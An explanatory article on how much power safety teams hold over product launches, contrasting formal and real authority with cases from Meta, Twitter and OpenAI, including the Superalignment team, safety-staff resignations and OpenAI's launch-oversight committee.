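# Authority of safety teams over product launches at social platforms and AI labs

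## What authority over a launch means

Launch authority is the power to approve, delay or refuse the release of a product, feature or model. Social platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) labs both employ staff to judge whether a release is safe. At a platform, those staff usually belong to trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces the rules against abuse and harm. At a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, they belong to teams that test what a model can do before its release. What these staff can do about a release they think is unsafe varies widely and is hard to tell from their job titles.

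Trust and safety is typically a cost center, meaning the company budgets it as an expense because it brings in no revenue. Product teams bring in users and sales through launches. A safety objection to a launch therefore tends to put a cost center in conflict with a team that earns the company money.

### Launches and the people who decide them

On a social platform, a launch may be a new feature, such as messages between strangers, or a ranking change, which is a new formula for choosing the posts each user sees. A ranking change can alter what everybody reads without visibly changing the interface. Engineers can usually test either kind of launch on a small share of users and switch it off again.

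The obvious launch at an AI lab is a new model. Other steps can also count as launches under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on severe risks. One is deploying an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, if it is a large step up in ability, even when only employees use it. Others are letting customers train an existing model further on their own data and publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy and keep. A lab can also give a model to selected organizations and withhold it from the public, so general release is a separate decision. Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

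OpenAI's document is an example of a safety framework, a lab's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, placed the Astra model above such a threshold in cybersecurity because the model, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. Legal requirements have also begun to matter, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. These frameworks change often. Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and in August OpenAI was preparing another version of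 its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A product manager usually proposes the launch and wants a date for it. Lawyers check whether the product is legal, policy staff decide what users may do with it, and safety staff look for ways it could do harm. On a young platform, founders and early developers write the first rules for users and later hand the work to a legal or policy team, according to *Policy Development*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* distinguishes safety teams grouped by job, by product or by type of abuse. The grouping probably affects how early a team hears of a launch, since a team attached to one product can follow its development.

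Executives settle what these people cannot agree on. Directors oversee the executives, sometimes through a committee. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent, it announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Many offices can have a stake. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel among those who may propose changes to the rules.

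### A scale of powers

The formal power of safety staff can be anything from a seat in a meeting to a refusal that nobody in the company can undo. From weakest to strongest:

1. Being consulted. The product team asks for an opinion and does what it likes with the answer. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group known as DTSP, lists among its good practices bringing in trust-and-safety staff early and incorporating their feedback "as appropriate", which leaves someone else to judge what is appropriate.
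2. A mandatory review. The launch cannot go ahead until safety staff have examined it. TSPA counts formal risk reviews before launch among the marks of the most mature companies. A review can end in an objection, and the launch can follow all the same.
3. A right to delay. Safety staff can hold the launch for a fixed time, or until they finish a test, but cannot refuse it for good.
4. A veto that executives can override. A veto is a refusal that the people who want the launch cannot set aside, so the product head has to find someone senior who will launch despite the objection. If the senior executives are themselves the people who want the launch, the veto shrinks to advice.
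5. A veto that only the board can override. A chief executive who wants the launch has to persuade the directors.
6. A veto held outside the company, by a regulator or by an employee with delegated sign-off, whose power to refuse comes from the law or a regulator and not from the employer.

A safety team's authority also depends heavily on the default outcome when it doesn't respond, which the scale leaves out. An understaffed team will delay a launch that needs its signature, even without objecting to anything, but will let through a launch that goes ahead unless someone objects by a deadline.

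### Formal and real authority

Everything on the scale is formal authority, the right to decide under a charter, contract, policy or law. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, regardless of who holds the formal right. In the paper's explanation, whether the holder of formal authority also has real authority depends on who knows what.

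The two economists modelled a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are bad enough that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. The boss learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the probability only by spending more effort. A boss who knows picks her own favorite and gains *B*. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favorite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice serves her. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

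*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

The second term covers the proposals she approves without being able to judge them. Refusing brings her nothing, and choosing another project without information would lose her money on average. His proposal is worth *αB*, which is more than zero, so she approves it. Suppose she is informed 10% of the time, he is informed 80% of the time, and *α* is one half. Her choice then goes through in 10% of cases and his in 72%, so he makes most of the decisions even though she holds the full right to decide. In the remaining 18%, nothing happens.

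Overload makes this worse, because a boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. Urgency also makes it worse. Aghion and Tirole showed that when a product has a shorter commercial life, a thorough check is less worthwhile and the boss is more likely to rubber-stamp the decision. An AI model that a rival will overtake within months has such a short commercial life.

Launch safety differs from the basic model in one important way. The boss in the model approves blindly because the subordinate's favorite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing, whereas a safety reviewer fears a launch that is worse than none. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that a boss who knows one of the projects would do damage can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules it out. The evidence has to be "hard", meaning that she can verify it. Otherwise she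 is back to trusting the person who wants the launch. Much safety evidence does not meet that standard. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to managers, draws on older contract theory for the point that safety margins are difficult to measure and to write into a contract.

Whoever chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can also gain real authority, even when managers keep the formal sign-off. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes this point about AI systems, but it also applies to a product team that presents two launch plans, neither of which includes waiting. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a usable test for sign-off. The person signing must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and have real power to override or escalate.

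A veto can also reduce the information that the reviewer receives. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests are far from the boss's tells her less when she can overrule him, because she can use what he tells her to do so. A product team that faces a safety veto has the same reason to keep early doubts to itself. A reviewer whose promotion depends on an executive eager to launch also has an incentive to tell that executive what he or she already believes. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) recounts Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men", in which staff gain by agreeing with a boss who judges them by impression.

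Safety advisers with no veto may still decide most launches if the chief executive is busy and trusts them. This makes real authority hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, asking whom the decisions benefit, and noticing whom people in the organization try to win over. They add that the count needs correcting because people stop proposing things they expect to be rejected. A safety team that has never refused a launch may have no power, or it may have so much that product teams drop their riskier plans before asking.

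### One launch, two answers

In an invented example, a platform has built a feature that introduces strangers with shared interests. The safety reviewer worries that adults will use it to reach children and wants six weeks to add an age check.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Value to the company of each week gained | 2 million dollars |
| Chance of serious harm if the feature launches now | 5% |
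| Chance of serious harm with the age check | 1% |
| Cost of the harm if it happens | 400 million dollars |
| Part of that cost the company bears | 80 million dollars |
| Part that users and their families bear | 320 million dollars |

Waiting costs the company 12 million dollars and cuts the chance of harm by four percentage points. That reduction is worth 3.2 million dollars to the company (4% of 80 million), or 16 million when the losses of users and families are included (4% of 400 million). The product head and the reviewer agree on every fact in the table, but the product head counts only the company's losses and chooses to launch, while the reviewer counts all the losses and chooses to wait. The age check justifies a delay of at most 1.6 weeks if only the company's losses count, and at most eight weeks if all of them do, or somewhat fewer if users would benefit from having the feature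 sooner.

Personal incentives widen the gap. The news site TechRound quoted Zvika Krieger, who headed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, as saying that privacy is not the focus of the job for the company's product managers and engineers, or what the company mainly evaluates them on. A reviewer who takes the blame for incidents and gets no credit for speed also has skewed incentives, and would hold this launch for twenty weeks, at a cost of 40 million dollars, to prevent 16 million dollars of expected harm.

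If the company only consults the reviewer, the feature launches today. If a review is mandatory, the reviewer's objection goes on record and the launch may slip by a few days. If the reviewer can delay the launch by two weeks, that is still too little time to finish the age check, and the product head can wait it out.

A veto that executives can override gets much of its force from what an override would cost the company. The case goes to the chief executive, who weighs the same 12 million against 3.2 million and would override on those figures alone, though the written refusal might make her hesitate. If launching against a recorded warning would raise the company's share of the cost from 80 million to 320 million, through damages and fines, waiting becomes worth 12.8 million to the company and she does better to wait.

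Giving the board the power to override changes the result only if the directors count different losses or know different facts. Directors who consider only the company's profit will agree with the chief executive, while directors with a duty to the public may agree with the reviewer. An outside regulator would count the harm to families and delay the launch, but it loses nothing from a delay and, like the blame-averse reviewer, could wait too long.

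All of these answers depend on the 5% estimate, so whoever produces it has a large part of the real authority. If the product team had run the tests and reported 1.5%, the age check would prevent only $2 million of expected harm on the full account, and everyone with a veto, including the regulator, would have reason to approve.

At a frontier lab, the estimate matters even more. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A delay that lowers the chance of a $300 billion disaster by one in ten thousand is worth $30 million, but a delay that lowers it by one in a million is worth only $300,000. No lab has a record of such disasters that would let it tell those two probabilities apart, and few companies could pay for the damage.

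### Four views of the labs and the platforms

One view is that the labs repeated the platforms' pattern, in which safety staff advise and executives launch under competitive pressure. A second view is that the labs gave safety teams more power than the platforms did, by writing thresholds, committees and responsible officers into published rules. A third view is that safety review works best inside product work, where reviewers can change a design before anyone has set a launch date. A fourth view is that the power to refuse a launch must lie outside the company, because everyone inside answers to people who want the launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

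Disagreement about whether a safety team has authority over a launch is partly about whether the chief executive can launch a product despite a safety objection. It is also about whether the team has ever used its power, since an unused power is little evidence either way. It is hard for a team to be both knowledgeable and independent, because the people closest to a product understand it best and depend most on those who want it shipped. Safety rules also may not last, because at most companies the leaders they restrain can rewrite them.

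## What power safety staff had at social platforms

Safety staff at the large social platforms could study a product, warn about it and propose changes. In the disputes that later became public, someone more senior made the decision, and in the two best-documented ones that person was the chief executive. Staff won changes, some costly to the company, by persuading executives. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and leaks at Twitter and at Meta, called Facebook until 2021. This evidence probably overstates how often safety staff lost, because few people leak a warning that their employer followed.

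### The cost-center claim

Facebook's civic integrity team had roughly 300 people working on the platform's role in elections worldwide, as Heath, a reporter at The Information, learned from internal memos in December 2020. Meta's responsible innovation team, which Zvika Krieger led until 2022, was far smaller. Its 20 or so engineers, ethicists and other specialists assessed new products and changes for possible harm, according to APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. A team that size could have reviewed only a fraction of Meta's launches closely.

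Neither team brought in revenue, and there are signs that the company treated safety work as an expense to hold down. Tennessee alleged in its lawsuit that Meta's leaders repeatedly declined employees' requests to fund measures that would have made Instagram less harmful. Massachusetts alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ignored top executives who asked for more investment in teenagers' well-being, The Hill reported. In September 2022, as its share price and profits fell, Meta disbanded its responsible innovation team as part of cost cuts, according to Fortune (2022).

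The allegations are weaker evidence than Meta's closure of the safety team. Every department has requests turned down, and a plaintiff has no reason to list the ones that leaders granted. A company that saw a safety team as an expense would be expected to close it when profits fell. But a Meta spokesman said most of the team would keep doing similar work elsewhere in the company, although they were not guaranteed jobs. A company that only wanted to keep expenses down would also be unlikely to assign 300 people to work on elections.

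Arturo Béjar ran engineering for Facebook's Protect and Care team until 2015 and advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. He testified that Meta consistently put profits ahead of safety and that product design focused on how often and how long people used the apps (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). His account is firsthand, but he was a witness against the company and his knowledge of it mostly ends in 2021.

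A legal department is also a cost center, yet a product head will rarely launch something the lawyers call illegal, because courts can enforce the law. Being a cost center therefore does not by itself explain why safety teams lacked a veto. Meta's privacy staff also had legal backing, since the company must review new and changed products for privacy risk before it launches them. Staff who worried about teenagers' mental health or false election claims had much less law to cite, at least until the lawsuits.

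### Cosmetic-surgery filters on Instagram

Some Instagram filters imitate the effects of cosmetic surgery on a user's face. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design at Meta, emailed other executives proposing to ban them, citing mental-health experts' concerns. According to Silicon Republic's account of the states' complaint, the responses were unanimously positive until one executive said that Zuckerberg questioned whether the filters "represent real harm".

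Executives had scheduled a meeting on the proposal for April 2, 2020. Someone cancelled it the day before, and that day Zuckerberg rejected the proposal by email and told staff to "relax" or "lift" a temporary ban then in force, according to the allegations in The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*. Supporters of the proposal therefore lost the chance to argue for it at the meeting. One employee, a mother of two, wrote to him that she respected and supported his decision but wanted to record that she thought it was wrong. Hinchliffe (2026) quoted her email while a trial over harm to young users was under way.

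Fortune (2023) wrote that Zuckerberg "vetoed" the ban on the filters. His decision let them back into the product, so in practice he overrode a safety objection.

The temporary ban had put the burden of proof on the people who wanted the filters. By asking for proof of harm, Zuckerberg moved that burden to the people who opposed them. This was a reasonable request from a chief executive, and Tennessee alleged that Meta already had strong evidence, since experts the company had retained overwhelmingly found devastating effects on young women. But expert opinion about mental health is seldom "hard", or verifiable, evidence, so whichever side has to provide hard evidence will nearly always lose.

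Meta replied to the lawsuit that every major platform and phone camera has filters, and that it bans those that directly promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin color or extreme weight loss. A filter can imitate surgery without promoting it, so this reply doesn't address most of the disputed filters. According to Hinchliffe, Meta responded to the problem by avoiding forcing beauty filters on young users. The states alleged that Instagram still offered filters mimicking cosmetic surgery in October 2023.

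In August 2026, Meta agreed to ban the filters for users under 18 as part of a settlement with the states (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The agreement came more than six years after Zuckerberg's email, and adults can still use the filters.

### Election measures and the end of civic integrity

Facebook's safety work got much further before the US election of November 2020. The company cut off political advertising, which cost it revenue, and quietly stopped recommending political groups to users. Instagram removed the tab showing the newest posts from hashtag pages for American users, to slow the spread of false claims in the final days. The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies, recorded all three changes. They were among dozens, according to Nieman Lab, a publication about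 journalism. It is unclear how many of the changes began with safety staff and how many with executives.

After the vote, Facebook rolled back many of its election measures. Instagram brought the tab back in early December. That month Facebook also reversed a ranking change that had favored authoritative news sources, according to a press report listed in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, by the campaign group Accountable Tech. Facebook had banned the original "Stop the Steal" group, which disputed the election result, but had not dealt with dozens of look-alikes. An internal review later described their growth as "coordinated" and "meteoric". Keeping the election measures might have slowed those groups, but nobody can test that now. Facebook's leaders were willing to accept a costly product change in an emergency, but they also decided when the emergency was over.

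In the same weeks, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team and moved the team's 300 people into Central Integrity, a larger organization under vice president Guy Rosen. Heath reported that the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, would probably look for another role. Former employees told reporters that management had grown tired of the team's criticism. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told BuzzFeed News, for a story on departing integrity staff, that the company was proud of its work on hate speech and the election and would keep investing in it.

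Either account could be true of the same reorganization. A bigger department may have more engineers and better access to the products, and a merger need not reduce the budget. But elections no longer had their own team, with a head who could take an objection to top executives. In August 2022 Chakrabarti, by then a former employee, noted that Meta's plans for that year's congressional elections mentioned no temporary ranking changes, and called this "a big step backwards from 2020". He was hardly neutral, having lost his team in the reorganization, and Meta could have made changes without announcing them, but he knew better than most outsiders what such a plan would normally contain.

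Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who gave thousands of internal documents to Congress and the press in 2021, testified that executives usually overruled the integrity team's proposals, and that Zuckerberg sometimes did so himself. Zuckerberg responded with a statement suggesting that the documents were cherry-picked to mislead, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. His objection has some force, because a leaked file can show that leaders rejected a particular proposal, but showing that they usually did so requires evidence about all the proposals, including those approved without dispute.

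### Who Instagram recommended to whom

A New Mexico trial produced evidence about Meta's recommendations, an area where a safety problem can last for years without a new launch. In June 2019, Meta staff examining inappropriate contact with children on Instagram found that teenagers made up 26% of the people the app recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them. In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Both documents appear in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

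This happened because Meta had set its algorithms to predict what each user would engage with and offer more of it, so an adult who followed children's accounts was shown more of them. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have given safety and well-being more weight in the algorithms' goal. He also testified that the company commonly judged changes by very short experiments. A short experiment can measure extra time spent in an app but will mostly miss harm that builds up over months. This puts safety staff at a disadvantage, because the product team can cite a measured benefit while the safety team has to argue that there will be harm without a measurement to support it.

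Several witnesses described a 2018 internal report in which Meta staff called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In an internal research presentation in June 2023, staff still noted that engagement had an especially strong effect on how posts were ranked for teenagers.

In its findings about these documents, the court described what Meta knew but did not identify anyone who considered a fix and refused it. The findings are therefore better evidence that research failed to change the product than that an executive blocked a change. At trial, PBS reported, Meta argued that it designs its apps to connect friends and family and does not try to connect predators. The judge accepted that Meta had significantly improved protections for teenagers, but said it had done so while the lawsuit was under way. He then ordered Meta never to recommend the accounts of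 New Mexico users under 18 to adults who have no connection with them.

### Paid verification at Twitter

Elon Musk took control of Twitter at the end of October 2022 and carried out mass layoffs within days. Until then, Twitter had given blue check marks for free to government bodies, businesses, celebrities and journalists whose identities it had confirmed. Musk planned to sell the check mark to anyone for $8 a month.

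Days before the launch on November 9, the trust and safety team prepared seven pages of recommendations to help Elon Musk avoid the worst consequences. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained the document and described it in *Elon only trusts Elon*. The team warned that motivated scammers might be willing to pay $8 for the check mark because it would carry their posts to more people.

Musk launched the subscription anyway. One paying impostor posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced free insulin, and another posed as the arms maker Lockheed Martin and said it would stop selling weapons to the United States and other countries (Fortune, 2022). Ortutay (2022) pointed out in *Twitter blue checkmarks go offline after wave of imposter accounts* that Twitter itself had approved the impostors' accounts. By Friday, November 11, the subscription was unavailable.

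The leaked document is unusually good evidence because staff wrote it before the harm, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Unlike the objection in the stranger-matching example, this warning concerned the company's own interest. The launch went wrong within two days, and Platformer reported that the hoaxes set off a retreat by advertisers, whose money the company depended on. Musk had told employees that Twitter might collapse without new ways to make money, and he may have thought a delay was the larger risk.

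Twitter was unusually unsettled in November 2022, and a more stable company might have listened to its safety staff. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, left that same week, along with other leaders responsible for privacy, security and compliance, according to Fortune (2022). Later that month, after the launch had caused damage, Musk told staff that paid verification would not return until the company had high confidence that it could prevent significant impersonation.

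### Changes that safety staff won

Some safety advice came early enough to affect a product's design. Meta's responsible innovation team advised Facebook Dating against a filter that would let users sort potential matches by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. When a product team takes such advice at the design stage, nobody has to block a launch, and there is no overruled objection to leak. The public record can therefore show that safety staff lacked the final say, but not how much influence they had.

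Safety staff were also more persuasive when outsiders were pressing for the same thing. Facebook gave up political advertising in 2020 when worry about the election was at its height. Meta added separate teen accounts, with stricter privacy and messaging settings, after newspapers reported in 2021 that it knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Child-safety experts and some former employees dismiss the new features as cosmetic, while Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's progress in court. The New Mexico judge's finding of significant improvements gives Mosseri some support. It also suggests that the threat of a judgment led to more improvement than years of internal research did.

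Trust-and-safety staff at these platforms were usually consulted, and sometimes they got a delay, as with the temporary ban on filters, which Zuckerberg lifted with one email. For risks other than privacy, there is little sign that they had a veto that was hard for an executive to override.

### How the trials over young users ended

Lawsuits over harm to young users went to trial in three places in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

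A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, $375 million in total. A judge then ruled in August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He did not order changes to autoplay or endless scrolling, partly because changing them at only one company could put it at an unfair disadvantage to its competitors. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS.

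The third trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18 and might have produced the fullest account of who decided what. Zuckerberg was due to testify. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The judge approved the deal the same day, so the jury never ruled on the states' account of the filter decision.

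The settlement still gives executives a financial risk to weigh before they override a safety warning. Spread over ten years, the payments come to at most about $1.7 billion a year, a modest sum for Meta at less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Before the deal, Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts called unlikely, if not impossible. The settlement also came years after the decisions it penalized.

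Meta must also accept an independent auditor for five years, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). The auditor judges whether the agreed protections are in place and working, and can take concerns to the attorneys general, but the announced terms don't let the auditor stop a launch. The New Mexico order is stricter on one point, because it bars Meta for five years from weakening the required protections for teenagers there unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. Meta's appeal could still overturn that order.

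## The view that AI labs repeated the platforms' pattern

On this view, AI labs kept their safety specialists short of resources and let executives decide on launches, much as the social platforms had. Several people who argue this used to work at OpenAI. Peter Salib, a law professor outside the company, made the case in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* in May 2024, days after OpenAI dissolved its best-known safety team. Salib (2024) noted that OpenAI's user numbers and valuation were climbing and that regulation was looming. He wrote that perhaps the company was "simply beginning to act like a normal company".

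OpenAI initially had a trust and safety department, as a social platform would. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company later stopped looking for a successor and replaced the department with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Preparedness assessed models for danger, and Superalignment studied how to control future systems smarter than people.

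### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Existing methods relied on human supervision, which OpenAI expected to fail once AI was much smarter than its supervisors. The team gave itself four years to find methods that would still work. It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on an enormous scale, which would require a great deal of computing power, or compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

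Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported, based on half a dozen sources, that the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

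Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because nobody had defined the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. In the ten months it existed, the team would have been due about 4% at 5% a year, and less than 2% on the slowest schedule. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted computing done elsewhere in the company. The refused requests are harder to excuse, because although every research team at a lab presumably wants more chips than it gets, OpenAI had publicly promised chips to this effort.

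The team's access to compute also seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a director, voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after that, though one said the team had struggled with it from the start. Without Sutskever, the sources said, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to win an argument over compute. The team had to win those arguments because it had no enforceable right to its share.

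Sutskever's departure became official in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike complained publicly that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

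Salib built his argument on these resignations. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place for a researcher who believed AI could be catastrophic to work on the problem, because it had the strongest models to study. Such a person would leave only if the company had plainly given up on safety. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because both leaders could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

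This reasoning applies better to Leike, who left in protest, than to Sutskever, who had tried and failed to remove the chief executive. Sutskever wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". That statement is also weak evidence, because, according to Kahn, people who criticized the company could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing it.

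### Departures from 2024 to 2026

By August 2024, OpenAI had lost nearly half of the roughly 30 staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. The count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April and whom Goldman (2024) interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. Some of his friends stayed to work on AGI safety, so not everyone who shared his fears drew the conclusion that Salib expected.

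Late in 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control a disproportionate share of AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a team member, left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted. In May 2026 she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said that when she joined, the company focused on research and people often talked about AGI and safety, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". TechCrunch quoted her in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

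Musk's lawyers had called Campbell to support his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Her account of the company's culture could still be accurate. The part of her testimony most relevant to launch authority concerned the board. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she worried after Altman's return that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. That experience matters because directors who cannot recognize a dangerous launch are unlikely to stop it, even if they have the authority.

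The complaints spread to specific products and to other labs in 2026. In February, a researcher quit OpenAI because she saw "a potential for manipulating users" in its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The same worry applied at Meta to products built around engagement. Safety researchers also left Anthropic that month, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* described his resignation.

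David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, which he explained in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, bears more directly on launches. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 of them, and he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He blamed the culture rather than the framework's wording or any failure by executives to follow it.

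Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Platforms launch products in much the same way. Robinson wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants instead (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson resigned after reports that the company had dismissed three other safety researchers.

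Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, went further that month. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff at the leading labs to quit. His advice makes most sense if those staff have little power over what their employers release. If they could block a dangerous launch, quitting would leave that decision to people less concerned about safety.

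Some readers of Robinson's essay were cynical about its timing and said that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they have sold. Being rich makes it easier to speak out, but it gives former employees no obvious reason to invent a problem, and those who still hold shares lose money if the company suffers. A bigger problem is that people who are satisfied with a lab's safety work rarely resign and write essays about it. The public record therefore exaggerates discontent at AI labs, much as leaks exaggerate how often safety staff lost at the platforms.

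### Research budgets and launch decisions

Superalignment was a research team with no launch authority. When OpenAI announced the team, it mentioned no role for the team in approving releases and described its work as separate from the existing effort to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. No particular launch was at stake when the team ended, so its end was not an override like Zuckerberg's decision on cosmetic-surgery filters. A company could deprive long-term research of resources and still let a different group stop any release it thought dangerous.

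The Superalignment team's experience is good evidence that executives decided how much compute safety researchers received, and that a public promise did not restrain them. A shortage of compute can weaken later safety reviews, even if the reviewers keep all their formal rights. Reviewers without enough compute to run experiments are like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves proposals she cannot judge. But Superalignment worked on systems that did not yet exist, so its shortage of compute probably had little effect on the launches of 2023 and 2024.

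Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding formal oversight of its launches. Less than ten days after it dissolved Superalignment, the company created the Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards (Fortune, 2024). By late 2025 the committee had four members, led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and could halt the release of a new AI system it found unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Facebook's civic integrity team had no comparable power when the company broke it up. OpenAI may therefore have strengthened its formal control over launches while cutting its safety research, so the claim that the labs repeated the platforms' pattern is too broad.

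The reported end of the Preparedness team would be a better test of the claim, because that team judged whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but confirmed that separate research leaders now cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. They all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web worried that no single team now considers all these risks together. Jain could do so herself, but she would depend on assessments from people who may work closely with the teams that want to launch.

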